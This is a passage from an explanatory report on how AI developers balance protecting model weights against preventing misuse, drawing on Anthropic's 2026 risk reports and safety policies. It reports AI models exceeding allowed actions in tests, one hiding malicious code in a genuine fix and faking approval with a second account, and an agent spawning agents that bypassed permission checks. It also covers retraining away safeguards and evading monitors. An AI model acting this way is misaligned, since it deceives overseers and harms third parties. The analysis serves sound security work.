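The total gives a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, the level is 0 and the scoring stops. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

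Anthropic plans to respond to a new jailbreak by retraining the classifiers on it, testing them and putting them back into service. If that takes too long, the company can change the model's standing instructions in the meantime. Failures that nobody has reported are harder to repair.

### 133 million exchanges without the biological classifiers

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed the largest known failure of its safeguards, which did not involve a jailbreak. The classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not been running on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

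The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the blocking was off because the traffic mistakenly carried a software setting meant only for internal use. Blocking and review were supposed to back each other up, but the same setting also switched off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nothing reached Anthropic's reviewers.

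Outside companies had vetted the contractors, and many of those companies couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic wrote that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of them. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. In effect, 50,000 people had the kind of exemption that Anthropic says it grants outside users only after checking them individually.

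Afterwards, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 came from contractors whose job was to test the model with dangerous requests. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 of the contractors' test transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with potential for both good and harm, but no clearly concerning misuse.

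This is fairly good evidence that no contractor openly used the models to plan a biological attack. The search found hundreds of deliberate tests, so it could recognise plainly dangerous requests. It is weaker evidence that no one did so while disguising their purpose, since staff read only 92 of the transcripts themselves.

Anthropic also argued that most of the conversations were short, and that serious help with a weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. Mowshowitz is less sure, because a person who has solved every problem but one may need only a single good answer. The two views probably apply to different people, since a beginner would need weeks of help but an expert might not.

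The gap also affected what Anthropic told the public. Its February 2026 *Risk Report* listed real-time classifiers and manual vetting of exempt users among its protections, and rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The classifiers were off for 50,000 people at the time. The company has since raised its rating for that period to "low", and says it did not consider the contractors' platforms in the February report.

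Jailbreak testing could not have revealed the problem. The testers spent thousands of hours finding out what happens when a dangerous request reaches a classifier, but the contractors' requests never reached one. Mowshowitz suspects that this kind of failure is more likely in general. Anthropic said the discovery made it think other similar gaps were more likely.

A developer therefore needs a list of every route to its model, just as it needs a list of every copy of the weights. For Larkfield, this would include its public app and API, the cloud companies that resell its model, contractors' platforms, outside testers, and the tools its own staff use. The list should show which safeguards are on for each route and who approved any exception. Larkfield could also send a harmless test request that the classifiers should always block through every route each day. If the system failed to block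 and record it, someone would know by the next morning. A check like this would probably have found Anthropic's gap in days rather than eleven months.

Some access routes need weaker safeguards. Testers, for example, can't measure what a model can do if classifiers block its answers. Other controls then have to contain the risk. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems on three occasions during such tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models were deliberately run without cyber safeguards, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left them connected to the internet.

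### Misuse by employees

Employees can misuse a model as well as steal it. Suppose a Larkfield engineer who has permission to use an unrestricted version of the model for research asks it for help breaking into a former employer's network. The weights stay where they are, so limiting outgoing data and requiring a second person to approve copying them don't prevent the misuse. Customer monitoring doesn't help either, because the engineer isn't a customer.

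Larkfield would need to apply the same layers inside the company. It could keep classifiers on for staff by default, grant exceptions for particular projects, and have someone outside the engineer's team review the records. The engineer shouldn't be able to switch the recording off.

Anthropic's experience suggests that harmful use is hard to prevent completely. Its August report describes an employee whose use of AI was neither logged nor covered by the automatic monitoring. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers holding very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs, which led staff to discover the agents. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. Nobody seems to have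 meant any harm, but a malicious employee could have used the same gap.

Even where monitoring exists, it may cover only a small sample. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company checked 0.2 per cent of one broad category of internal traffic. If Larkfield sampled at that rate and its engineer sent forty requests, there would be a 92 per cent chance that none of them was checked. Sampling can show how people across a company normally use a model, but it is a poor way to catch one person who misuses it briefly.

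Anthropic's internal monitors also look mainly for misbehaviour by the AI, such as deceiving its user or sabotaging a task. A model that faithfully helps a dishonest employee might not trigger them. The company aims to keep records of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people as well as by models. Mowshowitz judges that it is still not close to meeting all such goals.

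### Can a model be safe in itself?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that developers were wrong to look for safety in the model. Whether an answer causes harm depends on who receives it and what they do with it, and the model has no access to either fact. Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a dangerous link or giving away a password. The text may be identical to an honest message from a bank or an employer. The link or the sender's intention makes it harmful, and a model that only writes the text may have no information about them.

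A model trained to refuse anything that could form part of a phishing attack would have to refuse much ordinary office work, but if it allows that work, it will also help criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, for example in email systems that detect phishing and browsers that warn about dangerous sites. They thought refusals had some use but that developers expected too much of them.

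The engineer and the attacker who ask the same question about pump controls illustrate this point, as does the chikungunya grant application. Anthropic concedes much of it in its account of high-risk dual uses. Defenders regularly do even some of the things Anthropic prohibits, such as avoiding detection by security software.

However, this argument concerns only the information available to the model in a single conversation. A developer can get some of the missing context by vetting users and monitoring accounts. If the pump engineer applies for an exemption, Larkfield can confirm that the engineer works for the utility. If the attacker doesn't apply, Larkfield can still review forty requests from one account together to work out what they could be used for.

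*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public behind broader classifiers and Mythos 5 only to invited organisations. Nobody could tell from the weights how safe either arrangement was. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that safety is not a property of the model, and it also shows that a developer can do a good deal about safety without changing the model.

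The objection is much weaker for the few uses that would be harmful in almost any context. Very few people need step-by-step help to make a virus spread more easily between humans, and a developer can vet those who do. Blocking everyone else causes limited harm and may prevent a catastrophe, whereas the same policy would be absurd for help with writing emails. It makes sense for a developer to rely on refusals and classifiers for a short list of extreme dangers, and on knowledge of its customers for the much larger number of requests that could be innocent or harmful.

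Larkfield can see only what happens on its own service, so it doesn't know what a customer does with an answer or what the same person asks another company's model. If the attacker had opened accounts with four developers and sent ten requests to each, none of them would have seen more than a quarter of the plan. The developers might have recognised the plan if they had shared information. Otherwise, stopping the attack would have depended on the water utility's own defences.

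## Where the two goals depend on each other and where they conflict

A developer whose weights are stolen also loses most of its protection against harmful use, because the thief can run the model without the developer's classifiers and monitoring and can train away its refusals. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes robust safeguards for models with public weights as an unsolved problem, and cites earlier work in which a few hundred steps of retraining restored suppressed abilities at negligible cost.

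Preventing harmful use depends on weight security much more than the reverse. Larkfield's safeguards protect people only while Larkfield keeps its weights from being copied, but its weight security works just as well when its classifiers are switched off. Weight security also doesn't stop customers from misusing the model.

Better safeguards against misuse can make theft more likely. Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it checks customers more strictly and makes distillation harder, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. A criminal group that can no longer get help through Larkfield's API has more reason to break in. A developer that tightens its safeguards should therefore check whether its weight security is still strong enough to stop the attackers it now faces.

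### What survives a theft

Leaving harmful knowledge out of the training data is the most promising safeguard that would still work after a theft, because a thief can run the model without its classifier but can't use knowledge the model never learned. Several teams tested this idea in 2025 and 2026.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to find documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained Anthropic models from scratch without them. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over chance (2.9 of 8.7 points). Scores on standard benchmarks did not fall significantly. However, the unfiltered model had little of this dangerous knowledge, and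 the team did not test whether retraining would restore what filtering had removed.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data helps models resist harmful retraining, using models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their stricter filter removed about 8 per cent of the initial training documents, those containing several terms from a blocklist. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Safeguards added after training failed more than ten times sooner.

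Ten thousand steps is still a small obstacle. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing this filter would take less than $100 of computing if the attacker already has suitable text to train on. Getting that text may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues note that the research dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and that a truly dangerous equivalent might take much more expertise. An intelligence agency could afford to make one, but a ransomware group without a biologist might not be able to.

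Maiwald and colleagues also ran an experiment on protein language models, which learn patterns in the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins. They trained models without viral proteins, and these did worse on viruses but about as well on everything else. They then restored the lost ability by retraining the models on the missing sequences. Even for the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this took at most 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, or about $80.

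Other methods make the missing knowledge harder to restore. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Restoring the medical knowledge through retraining took 13 times as much text for the token-filtered model as for one treated with "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model.

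Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further in *DETER*, training the model against medical text at intervals while it learned everything else. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as they did when the model had only been filtered. If the same factor applied to the largest protein model, the attacker's cost would rise from $80 to $1,600, which is still trivial for anyone able to steal a frontier model.

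All these models were far smaller than frontier models, and the evidence on how size affects filtering is mixed. Rathi and Radford found that filtering made a bigger difference to larger models, and so did Maiwald and colleagues. But their results differ on how hard filtering is to undo. As a share of the original training, the larger medical models needed less retraining, while the larger protein models needed more.

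A model that scores badly on a dangerous subject may still learn it quickly, just as a student who has never studied viruses but knows the rest of biology well may need only a short course. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) defines resistance as the smallest number of retraining steps, *t*, after which the model's average error on the attacker's data falls to a chosen threshold, *ε*. As the title states, removing information does not guarantee that *t* is large.

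A thief may not need to retrain the model if they can give it documents containing the dangerous information. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 questions along with scientific abstracts that contained the answers, and the models did well. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, blocked this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents. They add that a model probably gives limited help when the attacker supplies the documents, since anyone who can find them can also read them.

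Filtering also takes knowledge away from honest users. To avoid this, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add small modules to the network during training and steer each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity, mainly into its own module. The developer can then switch a module on for trusted customers and remove it for everyone else. With the module removed, the model resisted retraining about as well as one trained on filtered data, although the test allowed the attacker only about half a million tokens.

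This helps after a theft only if the stolen file lacks the sensitive modules. If Larkfield serves every customer from one complete model, a thief who copies it gets all the modules. To prevent that, Larkfield would have to keep the sensitive modules on separate, better-guarded servers and load only the rest of the model on the servers that handle most customers' requests. For filtered models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement in which the developer keeps the dangerous knowledge in a database and lets the model consult it only for trusted users. A thief would then have to steal both the model and the database to get that knowledge.

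Filtering would have done little to protect the water utility. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as a willingness to help with harmful requests. The attacker's forty requests drew on ordinary programming knowledge, which Larkfield could hardly remove from a model it sells for writing software. Filtering is still worthwhile because it takes little computing; O'Brien and colleagues' filters used less than 1 per cent of the amount needed for training. It is a reason to expect somewhat less harm from a theft, but it doesn't justify guarding the weights less carefully.

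### Measures that serve both goals

Some measures help with both goals, though seldom equally.

| Measure | Contribution to weight confidentiality | Contribution to safe use |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring queries | Finds distillation and extraction from their volume and repetition | Finds dangerous projects from their content |
| Limiting the rate of use | Slows anyone copying the model through its answers | Slows automated attacks and repeated jailbreak attempts |
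| Having fewer routes to the model | Leaves fewer machines and suppliers to secure | Leaves fewer places where someone can forget to switch on a classifier |
| Insider programmes | Make it harder for staff to copy the weights | Make it harder for staff to misuse unrestricted versions or disable safeguards |

Query monitoring serves both goals only if the developer checks for both high volume and dangerous content. Anthropic's August report counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement in a high-risk area such as coding, cyberattacks or biology. Those transcripts can come from thousands of harmless-looking requests for data analysis, which a check for dangerous content would miss. The attack on the water utility took forty requests, too few for a volume check to detect. Both checks use the same records, so a developer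 that already runs one can add the other with fairly little extra work.

Monitoring can also catch a copy before anyone uses it. Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Detecting an imitation that early is much more useful than recognising it once it is on the market.

Other defences against distillation make a model harder to imitate but do little to prevent harmful use. Models often write short notes to themselves between steps of a task, and these notes are valuable for training an imitation. For Fable 5, Anthropic has a smaller model rewrite many of them as shorter paraphrases. Together with summaries of the model's reasoning, this clearly reduced what a student model gained in coding and cyber tests, with mixed results in biology. It would barely hinder a customer planning an attack, who would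 still receive the finished code.

An incident in April 2026 shows why the number of routes to a model matters. A few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained an API key by exploiting a flaw in a data collection platform. They used several models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The Next Web reports that Mythos Preview was available to them for about two weeks without biological classifiers. (This may be the episode behind earlier reports of a private chat group using the model.) Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody reached the weights, but a platform meant to make collecting ratings easier had given outsiders access to a restricted model without a major safeguard.

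Insider-threat programmes usually concentrate on protecting the weights. Anthropic's 2024 plans, for example, included several levels of clearance, rewards for reporting risks, and research tools that work without direct access to the weights. But an employee bribed to exempt an account from safeguards or turn off a classifier could cause serious harm without accessing the weights. Larkfield could require a second person's approval for such changes, as Anthropic does for access to the weights, so that no employee could make them alone.

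### Monitoring against privacy

Monitoring requires the developer to see what customers write, and many customers have good reasons to object. A hospital's requests may contain patients' records, and a law firm's may contain a client's secrets. If the developer stores conversations, an intruder could steal those as well as the weights.

Anthropic began keeping data for 30 days with Fable 5, even for customers who could previously insist on no retention. It wanted to catch misuse spread over many requests and attackers using stolen credentials, but business customers objected. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Anthropic then let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no retention until it could phase in a replacement, starting in autumn 2026. Under the replacement, these companies keep the records on their own servers or with certain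 cloud providers.

This arrangement is sensible when the customer is the victim, because a company whose key has been stolen wants to find the thief and will gladly search its records. It works less well when the customer is the attacker, who can delete or alter the records. Larkfield could therefore offer the arrangement to companies it has vetted and keep its own records for everyone else. The water utility's attacker had an ordinary account and would not have qualified.

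How long records are kept also matters. If the attacker had sent one request every two days, the forty requests would have taken 80 days, and a reviewer with 30 days of records would have seen only 15 at a time. Keeping records for three months would have covered all forty requests but tripled the number of private conversations in storage.

Encryption makes the same conflict sharper. Confidential computing protects weights by keeping them in a sealed part of the chip, and a developer can use the same hardware to hide customers' requests from its own staff. To keep some control over misuse, the developer can run classifiers inside the sealed area and release only their alerts. OpenAI has previewed a system meant to spot misuse spread across many requests without OpenAI reading the prompts.

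Flags are hard to act on when nobody may read the conversation. In the earlier example, only about one in 1,050 of Larkfield's flags was real, and reviewers found it by reading. Without reading, Larkfield has to block every flagged request, ignore most of the flags, or ask the customer for permission to look. Asking seems reasonable when the customer is a hospital, but it would warn an attacker. Automatic blocking is probably the best choice for the most dangerous subjects, since it requires no one to read anything.

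### How close outside testers should get

Outside testers can find weaknesses that a developer has missed, but each tester is another person with unusual access to the model. Bengio and colleagues list full access for auditors before release among the ways to reduce the risks of open-weight models, and testers of a closed model may want similar access. To learn how dangerous a stolen copy of its model would be, Larkfield needs someone to do what a thief would do, including retraining the model and removing its refusals. This test is the most informative one for weight security, but it also gives outsiders the closest access to the weights.

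Larkfield has three main choices:

- **A copy on the testers' own computers** gives them the most freedom, but Larkfield's weights are then only as safe as the testers' systems.
- **A room at Larkfield with no outside connection** protects the weights better. Testers have to travel, use approved tools and let Larkfield see much of what they do, which makes them less independent.
- **An interface that lets them retrain the model and switch off classifiers** keeps the weights on Larkfield's servers. It suits most tests of misuse but not detailed study of the model's inner workings.

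The third choice seems best for most testers, and the isolated room for the few who need to examine the weights directly. RAND's suggested limit of 100 people running their own code on the weights at SL3 is high enough to include a small outside team.

Such tests can cause harm even when the weights are secure. In August 2026, Anthropic relayed a report from Britain's AI Security Institute that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during testing. The testers had deliberately run it without cyber safeguards and given it internet access. The institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs a model acted against real targets. In the most serious case, the model tried to hide malicious code inside a genuine fix to someone else's software, then used a second account to make it look as though another person had approved the change.

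The weights were never at issue here. Cutting off the internet would have prevented these actions, at the price of a less realistic test.

Testers may also need to know how the safeguards work. An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic had patched some of them by August and left the details of others out of its public report. Details that help a tester improve the monitoring would also help an employee evade it.

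### Running the model on other people's machines

Customers often want to use a model through their existing cloud provider or on machines in their own building. Each cloud provider that serves the model needs a copy of the weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists this as one reason weights are becoming harder to protect, because new computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies. Monitoring also becomes harder, since another company may handle the traffic and customer accounts.

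Larkfield can reduce both problems by contractually requiring each provider to meet SL3, run the same classifiers and pass on alarms, and by testing whether they do. It would still depend on people it doesn't employ. If Larkfield fears a foreign intelligence agency, it may have to refuse to give providers the weights, since other companies can't hold them under RAND's SL4.

Both goals are harder still to meet when the model runs in a customer's own building. Suppose the hospital group that summarises doctors' letters wants the model on its premises so that no letter leaves. This would be excellent for patients' privacy, but Larkfield could no longer see how anyone used the model, and the hospital's staff would have physical control of the machine. Good enough tamper-resistant hardware could protect the weights, but Larkfield still would not know whether someone in the building was using the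 model to write ransomware.

The hospital doesn't need a model that can write ransomware. Larkfield could supply a smaller one, or a version without its cybersecurity module if Roland and colleagues' method works well enough on a full-size model. Theft of the hospital's copy and misuse by its staff would then matter less. Giving a less trusted place a less dangerous model is probably the best general answer to this conflict, although it fails for customers who need the dangerous abilities, such as security companies.

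### Isolation against availability

Isolating the weights makes them harder to steal but also makes the model harder to use. Limits on outgoing data restrict how many customers Larkfield can serve. If the weights are kept in only one place, customers lose access to the model when that place loses power. Larkfield can store an encrypted spare copy elsewhere and divide the key among several people, but starting the spare will take longer than switching to a second site already running.

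Isolating a model so that customers can't reach it prevents them from misusing it, but it also prevents defenders from using it. A hospital that relies on the model may suffer as much from losing access to it as from an attack. A slow approval process for everything that enters the isolated network would also delay repairs to the classifiers after someone discovers a jailbreak.

Larkfield could separate its models, keeping the most capable one isolated for its own research and selling an older or weaker one from ordinary data centres. This protects the most valuable weights, but customers have to wait for the best model. Larkfield could also prepare a fast route for classifier updates that lets small, signed files in and nothing out.

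### Giving up confidentiality on purpose

A developer that plans to publish its model's weights still has reason to guard them until release, because it may discover in testing that it shouldn't publish them. Publishing the weights gives up their confidentiality. Harmful use remains a concern after that, but the developer has few ways left to prevent it.

The arguments for releasing weights are substantial. Bengio and colleagues point out that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so without open weights many researchers and poorer countries could not study or adapt one. People have used open weights to serve minority languages and for specialised work such as medical note-taking. Users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, where the developer does not monitor their use, so monitoring does not conflict with privacy. More people can look for flaws. Supporters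 argue that release prevents a few companies from controlling the technology. When commercial models refused to help Hugging Face investigate an attack, it used an open-weight model instead.

Opponents answer that a release, like a theft, is irreversible and leaves the developer unable to enforce its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues add that attackers can study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. They estimated in February 2026 that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of open ones, which gives society some time to prepare, but not much.

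Much of the disagreement is about what to compare a release with. Supporters often look at marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. If three similar models are already available, a fourth may add almost nothing. This argument is fair for any single release, but small additions accumulate. If ten releases each raised the risk by 5 per cent over the one before, the total would rise by 63 per cent, even though no developer had looked reckless.

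In a statement on open-weight models, Anthropic says its main concern is the use of powerful AI by authoritarian governments, with cyberattacks and biological misuse secondary. It considers open weights irrelevant to the main concern, because the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret. Keeping American weights private would deny such a government a copy, but it would not stop the government from training its own model.

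A developer that relies on classifiers and account checks to make its hosted model acceptably safe can't consistently call the same weights safe to publish, because those safeguards won't go with them. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, so Anthropic could not publish those of Fable 5 without also publishing Mythos 5. OpenAI took a better approach with its gpt-oss models in 2025. Before release, it retrained them for harmful purposes and reported that even these versions stayed below its thresholds for high capability. That is evidence about what attackers can do with the weights, although an attacker with better data or later methods might do more.

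The case for release is therefore strong for models that could not help much with a catastrophe even after retraining, and weak for models whose developers say they need strict safeguards. For models in between, a developer can release the weights to progressively larger groups and watch for problems, but even the first outsider to receive a copy can pass it on.

### Dividing a budget between the goals

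Suppose Larkfield can fund only one large project next year, either weight security or safeguards. All figures here are invented. A theft would cause 100 units of harm, and misuse of the hosted model causes 10 units a year. If *p* is the chance of a theft during the year, the expected harm is 100*p* + 10.

| Chance of theft | Expected harm from theft | Expected harm from misuse | Saved by halving the chance of theft | Saved by halving misuse |
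|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 20% | 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

A theft would be ten times as bad as a year of misuse, so the two expected harms are equal when the chance of theft is 10 per cent. Larkfield should spend the money on safeguards if the chance is 2 per cent and on weight security if it is 20 per cent.

The calculation assumes that both projects cost the same. If halving the chance of theft cost four times as much as halving misuse, weight security would save more per dollar only if the chance of theft were above 40 per cent. Moving up a security level could easily cost that much more.

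It also treats the two harms as independent. Suppose the chance of theft is 9 per cent, so that safeguards save slightly more than weight security (5 units against 4.5). If stricter safeguards led some criminals to try stealing the weights and raised the chance of theft to 12 per cent, Larkfield would save 5 units on misuse but lose 3 on theft. The net saving would be only 2 units, so weight security would be the better choice.

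The value of a measure that serves both goals includes the harm it prevents under each. If filtering the training data reduced the harm from a stolen copy and the harm from misuse by a tenth each, it would prevent 1.2 units of expected harm at a 2 per cent chance of theft and 3 units at a 20 per cent chance. If such a measure cost little, Larkfield might get more from it than from a larger project aimed at one goal.

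The example also leaves out how long harm lasts. A stolen copy can keep doing harm after a year of misuse has ended, for as long as people find it useful. An average also doesn't distinguish many small frauds from one catastrophe. Finally, some of the harm falls on people who had no part in Larkfield's decision, and the company may be tempted to count its own losses more carefully than theirs.

The chance of theft is the hardest figure to obtain, because a developer may never learn that a theft has happened. Larkfield doesn't need an exact figure, though. If its security team thinks the chance is between 1 and 5 per cent, safeguards come first throughout that range under these assumptions. If the estimates run from 5 to 30 per cent, the choice depends on the true chance, which nobody knows, and Larkfield would do better to divide the money or begin with the measures that serve both goals.

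## How company policies and laws state the two goals

Once Larkfield has decided how to divide its budget, it has to put its promises in writing for customers, regulators and its own staff. It could make one promise about theft and another about misuse, or a single promise about the harm that either might cause. Anthropic has tried both approaches in its policies.

### Anthropic's paired standards

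Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks treated the two goals separately in 2024 and 2025. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a model that could help people make weapons of mass destruction to meet both an ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which concerned its use, and an ASL-3 Security Standard, which concerned theft of its weights.

| | ASL-3 Deployment Standard | ASL-3 Security Standard |
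|---|---|---|
| Result required | "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question" | "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" |
| People it covers | Customers and employees who use the model | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees without access to systems that process the weights, and states that don't single Anthropic out |
| Main test | Testers with realistic access can't consistently get dangerous help | Independent experts check the controls and try to break in |
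| Temporary measure if Anthropic can't comply at once | Block answers, or use a weaker model for the dangerous subject | Move the weights to an isolated network |
| Last resort | Withdraw the model from service | Delete the weights |

The two goals have different last resorts. Withdrawing a model stops customers from misusing it but leaves the weights for a thief to copy. Deleting the weights removes both dangers, but Anthropic loses its investment in training the model.

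The standards also had different triggers. A model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had to meet both standards. A model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic had to meet only the Security Standard, although Anthropic would also have to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. A model could therefore have ASL-3 protection against theft and only ASL-2 protection against misuse, so the description "under ASL-3" is ambiguous unless the company names the standard.

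The name ASL-3 is also easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. Anthropic listed the RAND report among several pieces of guidance it would follow "where appropriate", but did not adopt any of RAND's levels for ASL-3. The two schemes match most closely at level 2, where the ASL-2 Security Standard calls for a system that can likely stop most opportunistic attackers, which is almost exactly how RAND defines SL2.

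These separate standards depended on each other. Anthropic noted that a model might be unable to pass the misuse tests if its weights were public, since anyone could then train the safeguards away. It also planned to measure dangerous capabilities on versions of the model that did not refuse requests, because it assumed that jailbreaks and theft were both possible. The same tests could therefore show how much harm a jailbreak or theft might do.

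### Whom the Security Standard left out, and why

Version 2.2 excluded states that specifically target Anthropic, along with about ten other groups that have a state's resources. Anthropic expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these groups' ability to do harm. The exclusion therefore rested on a judgement about what they would gain from stealing the model, and it gave no assurance that Anthropic could keep them out. An intelligence agency with its own weapons experts may learn little from the model, but it could pass the file to an ally or lose it to criminals, who might gain much more.

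Anthropic gave a different reason for excluding employees who have access to the weights. According to the list of changes at the end of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the weapons danger comes from many people using an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak is more likely to cause this than theft of the weights, and relatively few employees could steal them.

This argument seems incomplete, because a single employee who posts the file online gives an unguarded model to everyone who downloads it. The number of possible thieves therefore matters less than what one of them might do. Anthropic could still be right that a jailbreak is the more likely route to harmful use, but to show this it would need to estimate how often employees leak things and how far a leak would spread.

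In the same list, Anthropic required the Security Standard but not the Deployment Standard for one capability, the ability to replace junior researchers. Yet it wrote that the dangers of a model with this capability generally come from AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, not from stolen weights. The requirement may still have been useful, since controls that keep an intruder away from the weights could also keep a model from tampering with its successors. But an auditor would have to work this out, because the standard's stated aim was to prevent theft.

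### One argument for both goals

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic had found that the capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it expected, and that some of the safeguards it had planned for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It also came to regard fixed lists of future controls as too rigid. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, recommends that a developer instead make "a strong argument" about who could do what with its model. For chemical and biological weapons, the argument should show that the model doesn't greatly raise the chance of certain people causing a catastrophe, whether "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". (Product surfaces are the apps and APIs through which people use a model.)

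| What the model can do | People the argument must cover | Security recommended to the whole industry | What Anthropic itself plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Well-resourced and well-staffed groups | Roughly RAND's SL4, depending on the attackers | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use |
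| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Users backed by leading states, and employees with the highest access | Roughly RAND's SL4 | Experimental security projects, records of all critical AI development, and reports that an outsider reviews |

The last two columns are easy to mix up. The policy mentions "SL4" twice, both times as a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic's own plan for models that help with new weapons mentions ASL-3 and no higher level of security.

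The security level in the bottom row also seems too low. An argument that covers users "backed by top-tier states" would seem to require SL5, the level RAND meant to stop those states' top-priority operations. Anthropic partly avoids the problem by counting only attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, so a state that joined such a regime would no longer count as a threat to the weights, though no such regime exists yet. Anthropic has also cited RAND's view that SL5 was "currently not possible", which may explain why it recommended the lower level.

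### What is gained and lost by joining them

The joint argument has the advantage of accounting for attackers' ability to choose their route. Under paired standards, Larkfield could tighten its API and pass the misuse test without considering whether the criminals it had turned away would now try to steal the model weights. With a joint argument, it has to consider what those criminals would do next. It also has less reason to keep strengthening its better defence when most of the danger comes through the weaker one.

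The main disadvantage of a single conclusion is that it can hide weak protection against one of the two risks. Suppose Larkfield estimates a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe through its API this year and a 3 per cent chance through theft. If the two are independent, the combined chance is about 4 per cent. Swapping the figures would give the same total, but Larkfield would need different people to fix the problem. An outsider who saw only the total couldn't tell which team had fallen behind.

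A joint argument about catastrophe also leaves out thefts that don't lead to one. The engineer who took Larkfield's weights to a rival caused no catastrophe, so the theft would hardly affect such an argument, even though a standard against stealing weights is meant to prevent such thefts. Investors and customers who care about theft for its own sake would need a separate promise.

Anthropic still separates the two goals in other documents. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which must describe its security, deployment and alignment measures, discuss how effective they are, and disclose noteworthy changes from the previous report. The policy requires outside review only if a model can automate AI research and the public report omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company,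 can also ask for a review.

A developer writing its own policy could still ask one question covering both weight theft and harmful use, but answer it separately for each, stating the attacker considered, the evidence and the result. This would add a page or two and keep most of the benefits of treating the goals together and of treating them separately.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its two thresholds are High and Critical capability. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches High if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical if it could introduce unprecedented new ones.

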